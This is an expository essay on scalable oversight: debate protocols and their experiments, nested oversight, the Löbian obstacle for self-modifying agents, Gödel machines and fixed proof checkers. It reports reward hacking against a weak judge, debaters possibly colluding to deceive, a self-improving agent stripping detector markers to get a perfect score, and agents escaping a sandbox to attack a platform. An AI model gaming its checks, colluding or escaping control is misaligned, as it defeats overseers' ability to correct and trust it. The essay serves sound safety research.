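After n − 1 rounds only one number is left, which the verifier can check directly. The permanent of a 30 × 30 table of zeros and ones is at most about 2.7 × 10^32. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime larger than that, the verifier accepts a false value with probability below one in 10^28. The lower bound still applies to the prover, which has to compute permanents to answer the questions.

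### Debate between AI systems

These protocols all need a mathematically stated claim. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a less formal protocol for questions that a person has to judge. Two AI systems defend opposite answers and take turns attacking each other's arguments. The judge, a person or a weaker AI, picks a winner, and training rewards that system.

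*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. One system writes the change, and another claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one call to a library, until they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

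Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that optimal play in a debate with a polynomial-time judge can solve any problem in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs reach. In Go, their example, two strong players can settle which side is winning by playing on, while the judge only checks the rules and counts the score. Irving and his colleagues call the theorem an analogy, and do not expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge has to look at very little of the transcript. The number of places the judge must check grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a constant number of places.

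Debate relies on an opponent, rather than sum-check's random challenge, to expose a false statement. The 2018 theorem assumes opponents with unlimited computing power, but Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras removed this assumption in 2023 with doubly efficient debate. One debater writes out a complete argument in steps small enough to judge, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with exponentially more. The method requires someone to write out the whole argument, which for the software change means documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

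### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Without the complete argument, a dishonest debater can hide a flaw where neither side can find it. Beth Barnes described this problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after it came up in experiments with human debaters. In her example, N is the product of two huge primes. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. The opponent can run a fast test showing that N is not prime, so it knows that one of the ten claims is false. But finding out which one means finding a factor of N, and no known method on ordinary computers can do that for numbers of this size. If the opponent picks a range to challenge at random, its guess will be wrong nine times out of ten, and when the guess is right, the dishonest debater can divide that range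 into ten again.

The practical worry is a claim such as "this program has no backdoor". A debater can split it into claims about the program's parts, and the opponent may have good evidence of a backdoor but be unable to locate it. Primes don't raise this worry in practice, because a judge could run the fast test too.

In prover-estimator debate, the reply by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the opponent no longer has to locate the flaw:

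1. The prover divides its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probabilities that the subclaims are true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and states whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this for the chosen subclaim, until they reach one that a human can judge.

The prover earns a reward only if it correctly identifies the direction of an error, and the reward is proportional to the size of the error. For the number N, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true while saying that exactly one is false. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a range without one, where the 90% estimate is off by only 10 points. One level down, the estimate is off by about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little from hiding the flaw. Rewards grow from round to round, so an honest prover facing a dishonest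 estimator can eventually recover more than it has lost.

The guarantee for an honest prover rests on two assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, overturning the majority takes serious flaws in a quarter of those favourable studies, which gives ρ = 4. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in the main theorem. The revision of July 2026 corrects it.)

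The stability condition is hard for safety claims to meet. The claim "No part of this program contains a backdoor" fails if any one of its subclaims fails, so ρ equals q when there are q subclaims. The honest prover's guaranteed margin then shrinks so much that the debate takes at least as much work as checking the full argument. A prover can sometimes make its argument more stable by supplying overlapping evidence, such as many tests of the same behaviour.

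The protection against a dishonest prover doesn't need stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some estimator can hold the prover's reward down with effort comparable to the prover's. However, this effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee is also an average over questions from a given distribution, so a system that answers very rare questions wrongly could still do well. It applies only if training comes close to the best strategies.

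### Experiments with weaker judges

Marro and colleagues tested whether people can judge narrow disputes about work they could not grade as a whole. In their critique-resilient benchmarking, an answer counts as correct if no other model can point to an error that an adjudicator confirms. Eight language models each wrote one question, with an answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for 352 questions in total. The seven other models then answered each question, producing 2,464 answers. If a model objected to an answer, the two sides could debate the objection for up to five turns each. The remaining models then voted, and people with master's or doctoral degrees settled every case in which the vote was not unanimous, which took about 90 hours of work.

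The resulting rankings agreed well with scores on three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. When single models replaced the human adjudicators, the rankings hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.98. This held even for GPT-3.5, by far the weakest model at answering the questions. But a ranking can stay accurate despite many wrong verdicts, and surviving criticism is weaker evidence than a proof. Among 3,779 pairs of answers to the same question that had survived criticism, 160 contradicted each other, according to a stronger model used as a reference. Each of those pairs therefore contained at least one wrong answer that nobody had shown to be wrong.

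Oversight looks much less robust in Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, who measured how it changes with the gap in ability. They had language models play four games in which a "guard" tries to catch or resist a "Houdini". From the results they fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability, measured in Elo points as in chess. They then estimated the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. For a total gap of 400 points, at which the stronger player normally wins ten games in eleven, they chose the best number of steps for each game:

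| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden traitor in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a planted fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. Success generally falls further as the gap widens. These rates are projections from fitted lines, using models from early 2025 or before that were only told to act as adversaries, so the exact percentages mean little, but the slopes are more informative. In debates on one set of questions, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the backdoor game, general ability helped the attacker more than the guard, mainly because stronger models more often produced a backdoor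 that worked. Engels and colleagues also note that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, in which case the argument for debate no longer applies.

More recent studies find that a critic helps some weak judges and not others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five combinations of a stronger model and a weaker judge, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The judge decided whether the stronger model's answer was right after hearing either that model's defence alone or both the defence and a critic. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three combinations and made no difference in the other two. In one of the combinations where the critic helped, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the model it was judging could solve 62.5%.

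Where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Five combinations are too few to show that this holds generally. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit beyond that of a single critique.

A judge also has to stay reliable when training optimises a system to win its approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge and only source of reward. Without a critic, the trained model soon learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to act as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic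 and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

This result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The judge was also not much weaker than the critic, since it could solve about two thirds of the problems itself.

People have similar weaknesses. Questioning a single chatbot is a form of what researchers call consultancy, where one system argues for an answer and responds to a judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats this as an interactive proof, but points out that the model's answers can steer the person's next question. Any limit on the chance of error therefore has to hold no matter how the conversation has gone so far. Sum-check avoids this problem because the verifier draws its challenges at random.

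In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about ten unfamiliar technologies. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. The improvement is real, but 57.6% is not far above guessing. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

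Rhetoric can move human judges towards right or wrong answers. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to identify the culprit in a detective story after reading a debate between two AI systems. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case, without changing the story's facts. The rewrites shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so an average piece of rhetoric may have less effect. But training a debater to win also selects for rhetoric that sways judges, as it did in the Gemini experiment, where the critic learned to write longer critiques because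 they won.

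## Verifying equals, successors and oneself

The judge in a debate can be weaker than the debaters because each dispute ends in something small enough to check. An AI system that rewrites its own code has a harder task, because it must approve a successor that may be more capable than itself before the successor has done anything. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives their starting point, the Vingean principle. An agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so an agent with a smarter successor has to reason about those actions in abstract terms.

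One such argument seems natural but depends on a problematic premise, that whatever the successor proves is true. It adds that the successor will act only on what it can prove, and concludes that its actions will be safe.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let T be a list of axioms that a program can write out and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write □p for "T proves p" and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Arithmetic can express □p because proofs are finite texts, which a program can encode as numbers. The statement that T is consistent is then ¬□⊥, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states:

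If T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□⊥.

Martin Löb proved a more general theorem in 1955. For every statement p:

If T proves □p → p, then T proves p.

T can prove "if T proves p, then p is true" only when it already proves p. Gödel's theorem is the case where p is ⊥, because □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes □p → p as a statement of self-trust.

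The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence about its own provability:

1. Gödel's methods give a sentence s that T proves equivalent to "□s → p".
2. If T proves s, then T proves □s → p. It also proves □s, because it can verify the proof of s, and so it proves p. T can formalise this reasoning, so T proves □s → □p.
3. Suppose T also proves □p → p. Combining this with step 2, T proves □s → p.
4. That is equivalent to s, so T proves s.
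5. T therefore proves □s, and by step 3 it proves p.

### An agent that approves its successor

Suppose an agent A takes an action b only if T proves Safe(b). A considers replacing itself with B, which is faster but follows the same rule with the same axioms. A reasons as follows:

1. B's code shows that B takes an action b only if □Safe(b).
2. To conclude that b is safe, A needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b).
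3. A can't predict which actions B will take, so it needs this for every b.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only for those actions that T already proves safe.

A therefore can't approve B in general terms. It can't even rule out that B will take an action A knows to be unsafe, such as opening two valves of a chemical plant at once. To prove on these grounds that B will never open both at once, A has to prove that T never proves this action safe. But an inconsistent T would prove every statement, so proving that T fails to prove even one would also prove that T is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

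Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A property "tiles" if each version of an agent passes it on to the next, as a tile pattern repeats across a floor. The Löbian obstacle prevents A from using this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself, whereas undecidability leaves some safe programs without a proof.

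Restricting the agents to short proofs doesn't remove the problem, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* establishes a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. The problem also extends beyond agents that use formal arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, and proposes two logics that avoid this.

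### Weaker axioms, probabilities and narrower claims

One workaround is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let T₀ be the usual axioms of arithmetic. T₁ adds the statement that T₀ is consistent, T₂ adds the statement that T₁ is consistent, and so on. An agent using T₅ can then approve a successor that uses T₄.

Consistency is enough here because of the form of safety claims. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, classify "this program has no exploit" as a Π₁ statement, a claim that each of infinitely many cases passes a check that a program can carry out. If such a statement is false, some finite run violates it, and T₄ can prove the violation by following that run. If T₄ is consistent, it can't also prove that there is no violation, so every safety claim of this form that it proves is true.

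The drawback is that each theory in the sequence must be strictly weaker than the one before, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, and the sequence eventually reaches T₀. A designer can loosen this limit by starting with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, whose axioms take only a few lines to describe, and a successor with weaker axioms can still be much better at finding proofs. But the designer has to fix the maximum number of rewrites in advance, and no agent in the sequence can approve a successor with axioms as strong as its own.

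Another approach replaces proof with probability. By Tarski's theorem, a language like that of arithmetic cannot define its own truth, but Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that an agent can come very close with probabilities. Their reflection principle requires that if the probability the agent gives to a sentence lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does.

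The sentence G states "P(G) is less than 0.5", where P(G) is the probability an agent assigns to G. If P(G) were 0.3, the agent would be certain that P(G) is less than 0.5 and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were 0.8, the agent would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly 0.5. This causes no contradiction because the agent knows P(G) to any finite precision but never exactly. Christiano and colleagues proved that probabilities with this property exist, but no computer could run their construction.

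Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, comes with an algorithm, but it is far too slow for practical use. The algorithm treats each mathematical statement as a share that pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. It sets prices for these shares every day while a theorem prover slowly settles more statements. It chooses the prices so that no polynomial-time betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

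The prices then serve as probabilities for computations that nobody has run. If no fast strategy can predict distant digits of π, for example, the price of "this digit is 7" settles near 10% for digits well beyond those already computed. The algorithm also comes to assign high probability to the claim that T has no proof of a contradiction below a given length, even when that length is far greater than any it has had time to search. It can therefore reach high confidence in its axioms without proving them consistent. However, these guarantees hold only eventually, and they don't specify when a particular price will be reliable.

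Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. They sketch proofs that, under strong assumptions, an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers to modify itself. For their most developed result, they assume that a modification can change only one of the agent's responses and can't force further modifications. They also assume that the agent values its later choice as accurately as if it knew what the choice would be, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move is before you know the move. An agent that doesn't want to change itself will also keep any bad goals it has.

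*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that proofs about the outside world are no more reliable than statistics, because they depend on assumed probabilities. This objection is fair when the proof is that a successor will benefit people, but much weaker when the proof is about the successor's code, such as one that shows the code never calls a certain function.

A proof of that narrower kind also avoids Löb's theorem. Suppose A supplies the integers for the doubling program and will hand the job to B. The total stays even whatever integers B sends, so A can prove this without relying on B's reasoning. Similarly, a robot whose shield enforces the stopping distance can replace its planner with a much better one, and the proof about the shield still applies. But a system that keeps improving may eventually try to redesign the shield too, and someone must then approve the new design.

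### Gödel machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, can redesign every part of itself, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, its environment and the utility it is meant to maximise. One part of the machine acts in the world while another searches for proofs:

1. The searcher writes a candidate program, called switchprog, that would rewrite the machine.
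2. It looks for a proof that running switchprog now gives higher expected utility than continuing the search.
3. If it finds one, the machine runs switchprog, which may replace anything, including the searcher.

Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal because the alternative, continuing the search, includes all the better changes that the machine might find later. The change is optimal only relative to the axioms, and the machine never makes a beneficial change without a proof that it is beneficial. Löb's theorem can also cause trouble here, because the value of a rewrite depends on the further rewrites that the new version will prove beneficial.

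The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, replaced proof with testing. It is a coding agent that edits its own code, tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of working versions to build on. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) points out that such systems improve their benchmark results without having to prove anything. The tests can fail as a safeguard. When Zhang's team tried to reduce false reports of tool use, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that their detector relied on.

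*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can accept exactly the updates that are improvements. The counterexample works like the program G in the halting proof. It runs the gate on its own code, then performs well if the gate rejects it and badly if the gate accepts it. Making the gate random doesn't help, because a program could simulate every sequence of coin tosses and turn the random gate into a deterministic one.

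A gate can check a limited score exactly, such as performance over the first 1,000 steps, if it has a finite list of candidates to try. But Moser and colleagues also construct a chain of updates in which the limited score always rises while the true score always falls. For example, if each update gains 1 point during the tested steps and loses 2 points later, 100 updates raise the limited score by 100 points and lower the true score by 100 points.

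*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness of testing, the risk that a bad update eventually passes by luck when there are many. It divides a total error budget among the updates. An overseer who accepts a 5% chance of ever approving an update that isn't an improvement could allow 2.5% for the first update, 1.25% for the second, and so on. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, each halving of the allowance requires only a fixed number of additional failure-free tests. This controls statistical error in the chosen score, so an update that raises the score but does harm elsewhere can still pass.

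### Does safety survive self-modification?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can establish in advance whether a safe system will stay safe after changing itself. He represents self-modification by a computable rule Φ that turns any program x into its next version, Φ(x). He assumes that the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour, that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe and stays unsafe, and that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe. His persistence theorem is that, under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) have the same status, both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

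The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support his conclusion that no algorithm can decide whether Φ(x) is safe even when x is known to be safe. In his own example, "safe" means giving an output on every input, and Φ changes a program so that it gives an output only on input 0. Φ therefore makes every safe program unsafe, so the answer is always "no" when x is known to be safe. The undecidable question is whether x is safe to begin with.

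His conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose each initial program only prints the text of some program T, and Φ replaces it with one that runs T in isolation and then performs the unsafe action. Every initial program is plainly safe, but the next version is safe exactly when T never stops. No algorithm can decide that for every T, so under this rule no algorithm can always predict whether a program known to be safe will stay safe.

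Gumbau Mezquita goes further and claims that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe. The doubling program is a counterexample. Suppose it rewrites its method of choosing integers every day but can't alter the line that doubles them. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet the proof that its totals are even covers every version. He accepts that a system restricted to certain modifications can fall outside his theorem, though it loses some capacity for self-improvement.

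### The regress of supervisors

A second AI could supervise the first, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that this only moves the problem to the supervisor. In his model, each supervisor is Turing-complete and modifies itself under a rule of the same disruptive kind, so by the persistence theorem, no algorithm can certify that it will remain a correct supervisor. Adding more supervisors does not solve this, because any finite chain has an uncertified system at the top, and an infinite chain has no level at which the problem ends.

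He argues that supervisors must be Turing-complete because a weaker one can inspect only a limited window of behaviour, and the supervised system can misbehave outside it. That is true of an overseer who judges by sampled outputs. But an overseer can also check a proof, and a short proof can cover infinitely many runs, as the one about even totals does. Kang and Kim point out that checking a supplied proof always finishes within a number of steps we can bound in advance. A program that only checks proofs doesn't need to be Turing-complete.

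The regress also depends on the premise that every supervisor modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita assumes this in his theorem without arguing for it. It doesn't follow from Turing-completeness, because a Python interpreter can run any program without changing its own code.

### A fixed checker

If the supervisor at the top is a fixed proof checker, the regress stops there. The design combines proof-carrying code with induction:

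1. The overseer writes a specification requiring that a version never performs the forbidden action and never tampers with the checker while it runs.
2. The overseer installs an initial version after checking a proof that it meets the specification.
3. The running version may propose any successor, together with a proof that the successor meets the specification.
4. The checker installs the successor if the proof is valid. Otherwise the current version stays in place.

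The initial version is safe, and each replacement keeps the system safe, so every later version is safe.

This arrangement avoids the Löbian obstacle because no version has to prove that everything its successor proves is true. Each proof covers only what one version does until it is replaced, and the checker examines that proof directly. The overseer still has to assume that T is consistent, which T can't prove, but this single assumption is made from outside the system and doesn't get stronger as versions accumulate.

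Even the checker can change in some ways. Suppose a version designs a faster checker and proves in T that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of p, T proves p. This doesn't require the step from □p to p that Löb's theorem blocks, so the old checker can verify the proof and hand over to the new one. The old checker can't approve a checker with stronger axioms this way, because the new one may accept statements that T doesn't prove. People would have to decide whether to accept the new axioms.

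Gumbau Mezquita objects that rechecking each version does not guarantee correctness in general. But if T is consistent and the checker works, approval is reliable for Π₁ safety claims. The checker is still incomplete, because it rejects safe successors that come without a proof. One example is the self-contradictory candidate described by Moser and colleagues. No correct proof that it is an improvement can exist, because accepting it would make it perform badly. The checker therefore rejects it and misses a real improvement.

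He also warns of a period when a new version is acting but nobody has certified it. The checker avoids this by leaving the old version in control until the check is finished. The delay could matter for a system that has to adapt quickly, such as one responding to a cyberattack.

The checker must sit where the system can't edit it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that for one class of self-modifying programs, some sequence of rewrites leads to any given source code, and no part of the program is immune to change. A sandbox can pass its tests and still fail to keep the checker separate. Kang and Kim recount how OpenAI's agents escaped a tested and validated sandbox in July 2026 through the package registry, which had some internet access. Roughly 700 agents then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

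Some existing systems use parts of this design. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents rewrite their own methods for proving theorems, but they can't edit Lean or the scoring code. Lean certifies the theorems the agents prove, but not the safety of each new agent. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) comes closer to checking safety. Its checker exhaustively searches a bounded model of the system for ways to bypass the safety controls. Its self-improvement loop can only tighten the system's restrictions. The search covers only the model, so the overseer needs separate evidence that the running software matches it.

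If the successor is a large neural network, nobody can yet prove that its weights will produce good behaviour in general. But a proof can still show that the ordinary code around the network passes every action through a verified shield. The checker could then accept new weights without analysing them, and the guarantee would cover whatever the shield enforces.

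## Must the overseer outrank what it oversees?

A fixed proof checker can approve successors far more capable than itself, which is hard to square with the outranking claim. The argument for that claim runs as follows:

1. To verify a system, an overseer must represent its behaviour.
2. To represent the behaviour, the overseer must contain a description or a simulation of the system.
3. Whatever contains a description or simulation of a system is at least as complex or powerful as the system.

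People have defended parts of this argument with results from psychology, cybernetics, logic and complexity theory. Each result measures rank differently, so it matters what the overseer is supposed to have more of.

### Hayek's sorting machine

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that anything that classifies objects must have a more complex structure than those objects. It would follow that no mind can fully explain a mind as complex as itself. He measured an object's complexity by the number n of classes it belongs to. An apparatus that distinguishes objects by n yes-or-no attributes needs a separate response for each of the 2^n combinations, which is about a million responses for 20 attributes. His simplest example is a machine that sorts objects by length, which must be able to respond to many lengths even though each object has only one.

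This compares the attributes one object has with all the responses the apparatus could give. By the same measure, a kitchen scale that can show 1,000 weights is more complex than a potato or a cook, since each has only one weight. If we count parts instead, the difference disappears, because 20 yes-or-no sensors can produce a million different responses.

Hayek also allowed for much of what a verifier does. He distinguished a detailed explanation from an "explanation of the principle", which covers only what a whole class of events has in common. Someone who understands clockwork knows why the hands turn at a constant speed, but not where the hands of a particular clock are at a given moment. Hayek thought that people could explain the principle of their own minds. He conceded that people who knew this principle might build a machine that predicts what the brain will do, so his limit applies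 to a mind working without tools.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, of that System, seem from the title to prove the second premise. Their theorem is narrower. Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's response, and Z the outcome, which S and R determine together. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of Z, a measure of how much the outcome varies, as low as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state:

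1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to one state in two ways that lead to different outcomes.
2. It could use one response a little more often and the other less, choosing the direction that makes the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal.
3. This would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal after all.
4. All its responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss.

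Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its response is a function of the system's state. But a function can discard almost all the information about that state. A smoke alarm's response is a function of the state of an entire building, and nobody could reconstruct the building from that response. A regulator that never does anything also counts as a model in this sense, since a constant is a function. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, but call them unnecessarily complex.

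John Wentworth's post *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) points out that the theorem's proof gives the regulator the system's state, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct. A comment on the post adds that a low-entropy outcome need not be good. If a city's streets fill with rubbish whenever nobody intervenes, a regulator that does nothing achieves a perfectly steady outcome. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a different version, in which an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having a model, though that model may be trivial.

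Wentworth also worked out when a regulator does need a real model. In his version, information arrives in two stages, and the regulator must decide after the first what to store. The second stage determines its task. Suppose the possible tasks are so varied that any difference in what the first stage revealed about the system could change the best response to one of them. Then a regulator that performs optimally and stores no more than necessary must store exactly what the first stage revealed about the system.

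Suppose an overseer sees a million-digit number and must answer a question about it later. If the question could be about any digit, the overseer has to remember all of them. If it knows the question will be whether the number is even, it only has to remember one bit. A verifier with a fixed specification also knows its question in advance, so it can use over-approximation to discard details that don't affect the property it is checking. An overseer that wants to be able to answer any question about the system later needs a full model.

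### Programs that contain themselves

It may seem that nothing can contain a complete description of itself. Hayek argued that a full account of how the mind pictures the world would have to include a picture of that picture, then a picture of that one, and so on for ever. Programs can avoid this regress. The following Python program prints its own text exactly:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
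```

The first line stores a template. The second prints the template with a quoted copy of the template inserted at `%r`. The program avoids a regress by using the template twice, once as the pattern to fill in and once as the text to insert. Programs that print their own text are called quines.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 generalises this. For any program that takes the text of a program as input, there is another program that does the same thing with its own text. A program can therefore count its own lines, check that it contains no command to open a network connection, or simulate itself step by step. It can't use its text to predict its answer and then give the opposite, because any answer it gave would contradict the prediction. So even a complete description of a system doesn't always make it predictable. The limits on what a system can prove about itself have other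 causes, such as Löb's theorem.

A small machine can also simulate programs much longer than itself. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin published a universal Turing machine with four states, six symbols and only 22 instructions. With enough tape and time, it can run any existing program written on its tape, including the largest AI models.

The machine and its tape together are longer than the program they simulate, but counting the tape reduces the third premise to the claim that an overseer needs somewhere to store the program. A hard disk meets this requirement without being more capable than the AI model stored on it.

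Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which vast civilisations develop. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so nothing those civilisations learn adds to the complexity of their universe. But an overseer could make itself more complex just by filling its memory with random data, and it would be no better at verification.

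### Complex behaviour that is easy to certify

Munawar Hasan's *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that description length limits verification even so. It builds on a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Write K(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, and let T be a list of axioms that proves only true statements. Chaitin's theorem is that T proves no statement of the form "K(x) > n" once n is large enough, although all but finitely many strings satisfy it:

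1. Suppose T proves such statements for arbitrarily large n.
2. Write a program that goes through T's proofs one by one until it finds a proof that K(x) > n for some particular x, and then prints that x.
3. The program's length is a constant plus the few bits needed to specify n. If the constant is 1,000 bits and n is a million, the total is about 1,020 bits.
4. The program therefore prints, from about 1,020 bits, a string that supposedly needs more than a million. T has proved a false statement, which contradicts the assumption.

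Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and a policy as a single string x, and writes P(x) for "the output complies with the policy". His theorem is that, for large n, the formal theory T can't prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n", where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. This is correct, but it follows from Chaitin's theorem whatever P is, because T can't prove K(x) > n. He then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. That doesn't follow, because certifying compliance only requires a proof of P(x).

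One example is the policy "x ends in 0". If we toss a coin a million times, write down the results as zeros and ones, and add a 0 at the end, the string almost certainly has very high complexity. T can't prove that it does, but anyone can certify that the string complies by looking at its last digit. This policy also meets Hasan's own condition that a large share of strings comply, since half the strings of any length end in 0.

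The same is true of more realistic policies. One of Hasan's examples is a minimum stopping distance for a self-driving car. A record of the car's surroundings may contain millions of bits of unpredictable sensor noise, but checking the stopping distance takes only the recorded speed, the distance to the obstacle and a little arithmetic.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. This is good advice, but it would fail if his conclusion were right, because T would contain no proof to attach in the cases it couldn't certify.

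### Understanding a network can shorten the proof

Description length does matter in another way. A proof that lists a network's answer to every input is very long, and an overseer who understands how the network works may find a much shorter one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on 151 small transformers, each trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Mechanistic interpretability means working out a network's algorithm from its weights.

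These networks turned out to use a simple method. They give each number a weight that increases steeply with its size, about 3.4 times for each step up, and then copy the number with the most weight. Gross and colleagues used this understanding to construct 102 ways of proving a lower limit on a network's accuracy. Three of them illustrate the trade-off, with averages over all 151 networks:

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
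|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since it tests all 16.8 million sequences | About 140 trillion | 99.92% (exact) |
| The network's division into separate paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also how the weight depends on a number's size | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than testing every input. It works because a network of this form that is right on certain sequences containing at most three different numbers must also be right on the other sequences that can be built from those numbers. Shorter proofs required more understanding but usually gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger when the explanation matched the network more closely.

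The main obstacle was noise, the many small and seemingly unstructured effects that an explanation leaves out. A proof has to cover the case where these effects combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's tables of weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. The errors mostly don't build up in practice, but there may be no short explanation for this. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic arguments about typical cases, the approach ARC is pursuing.

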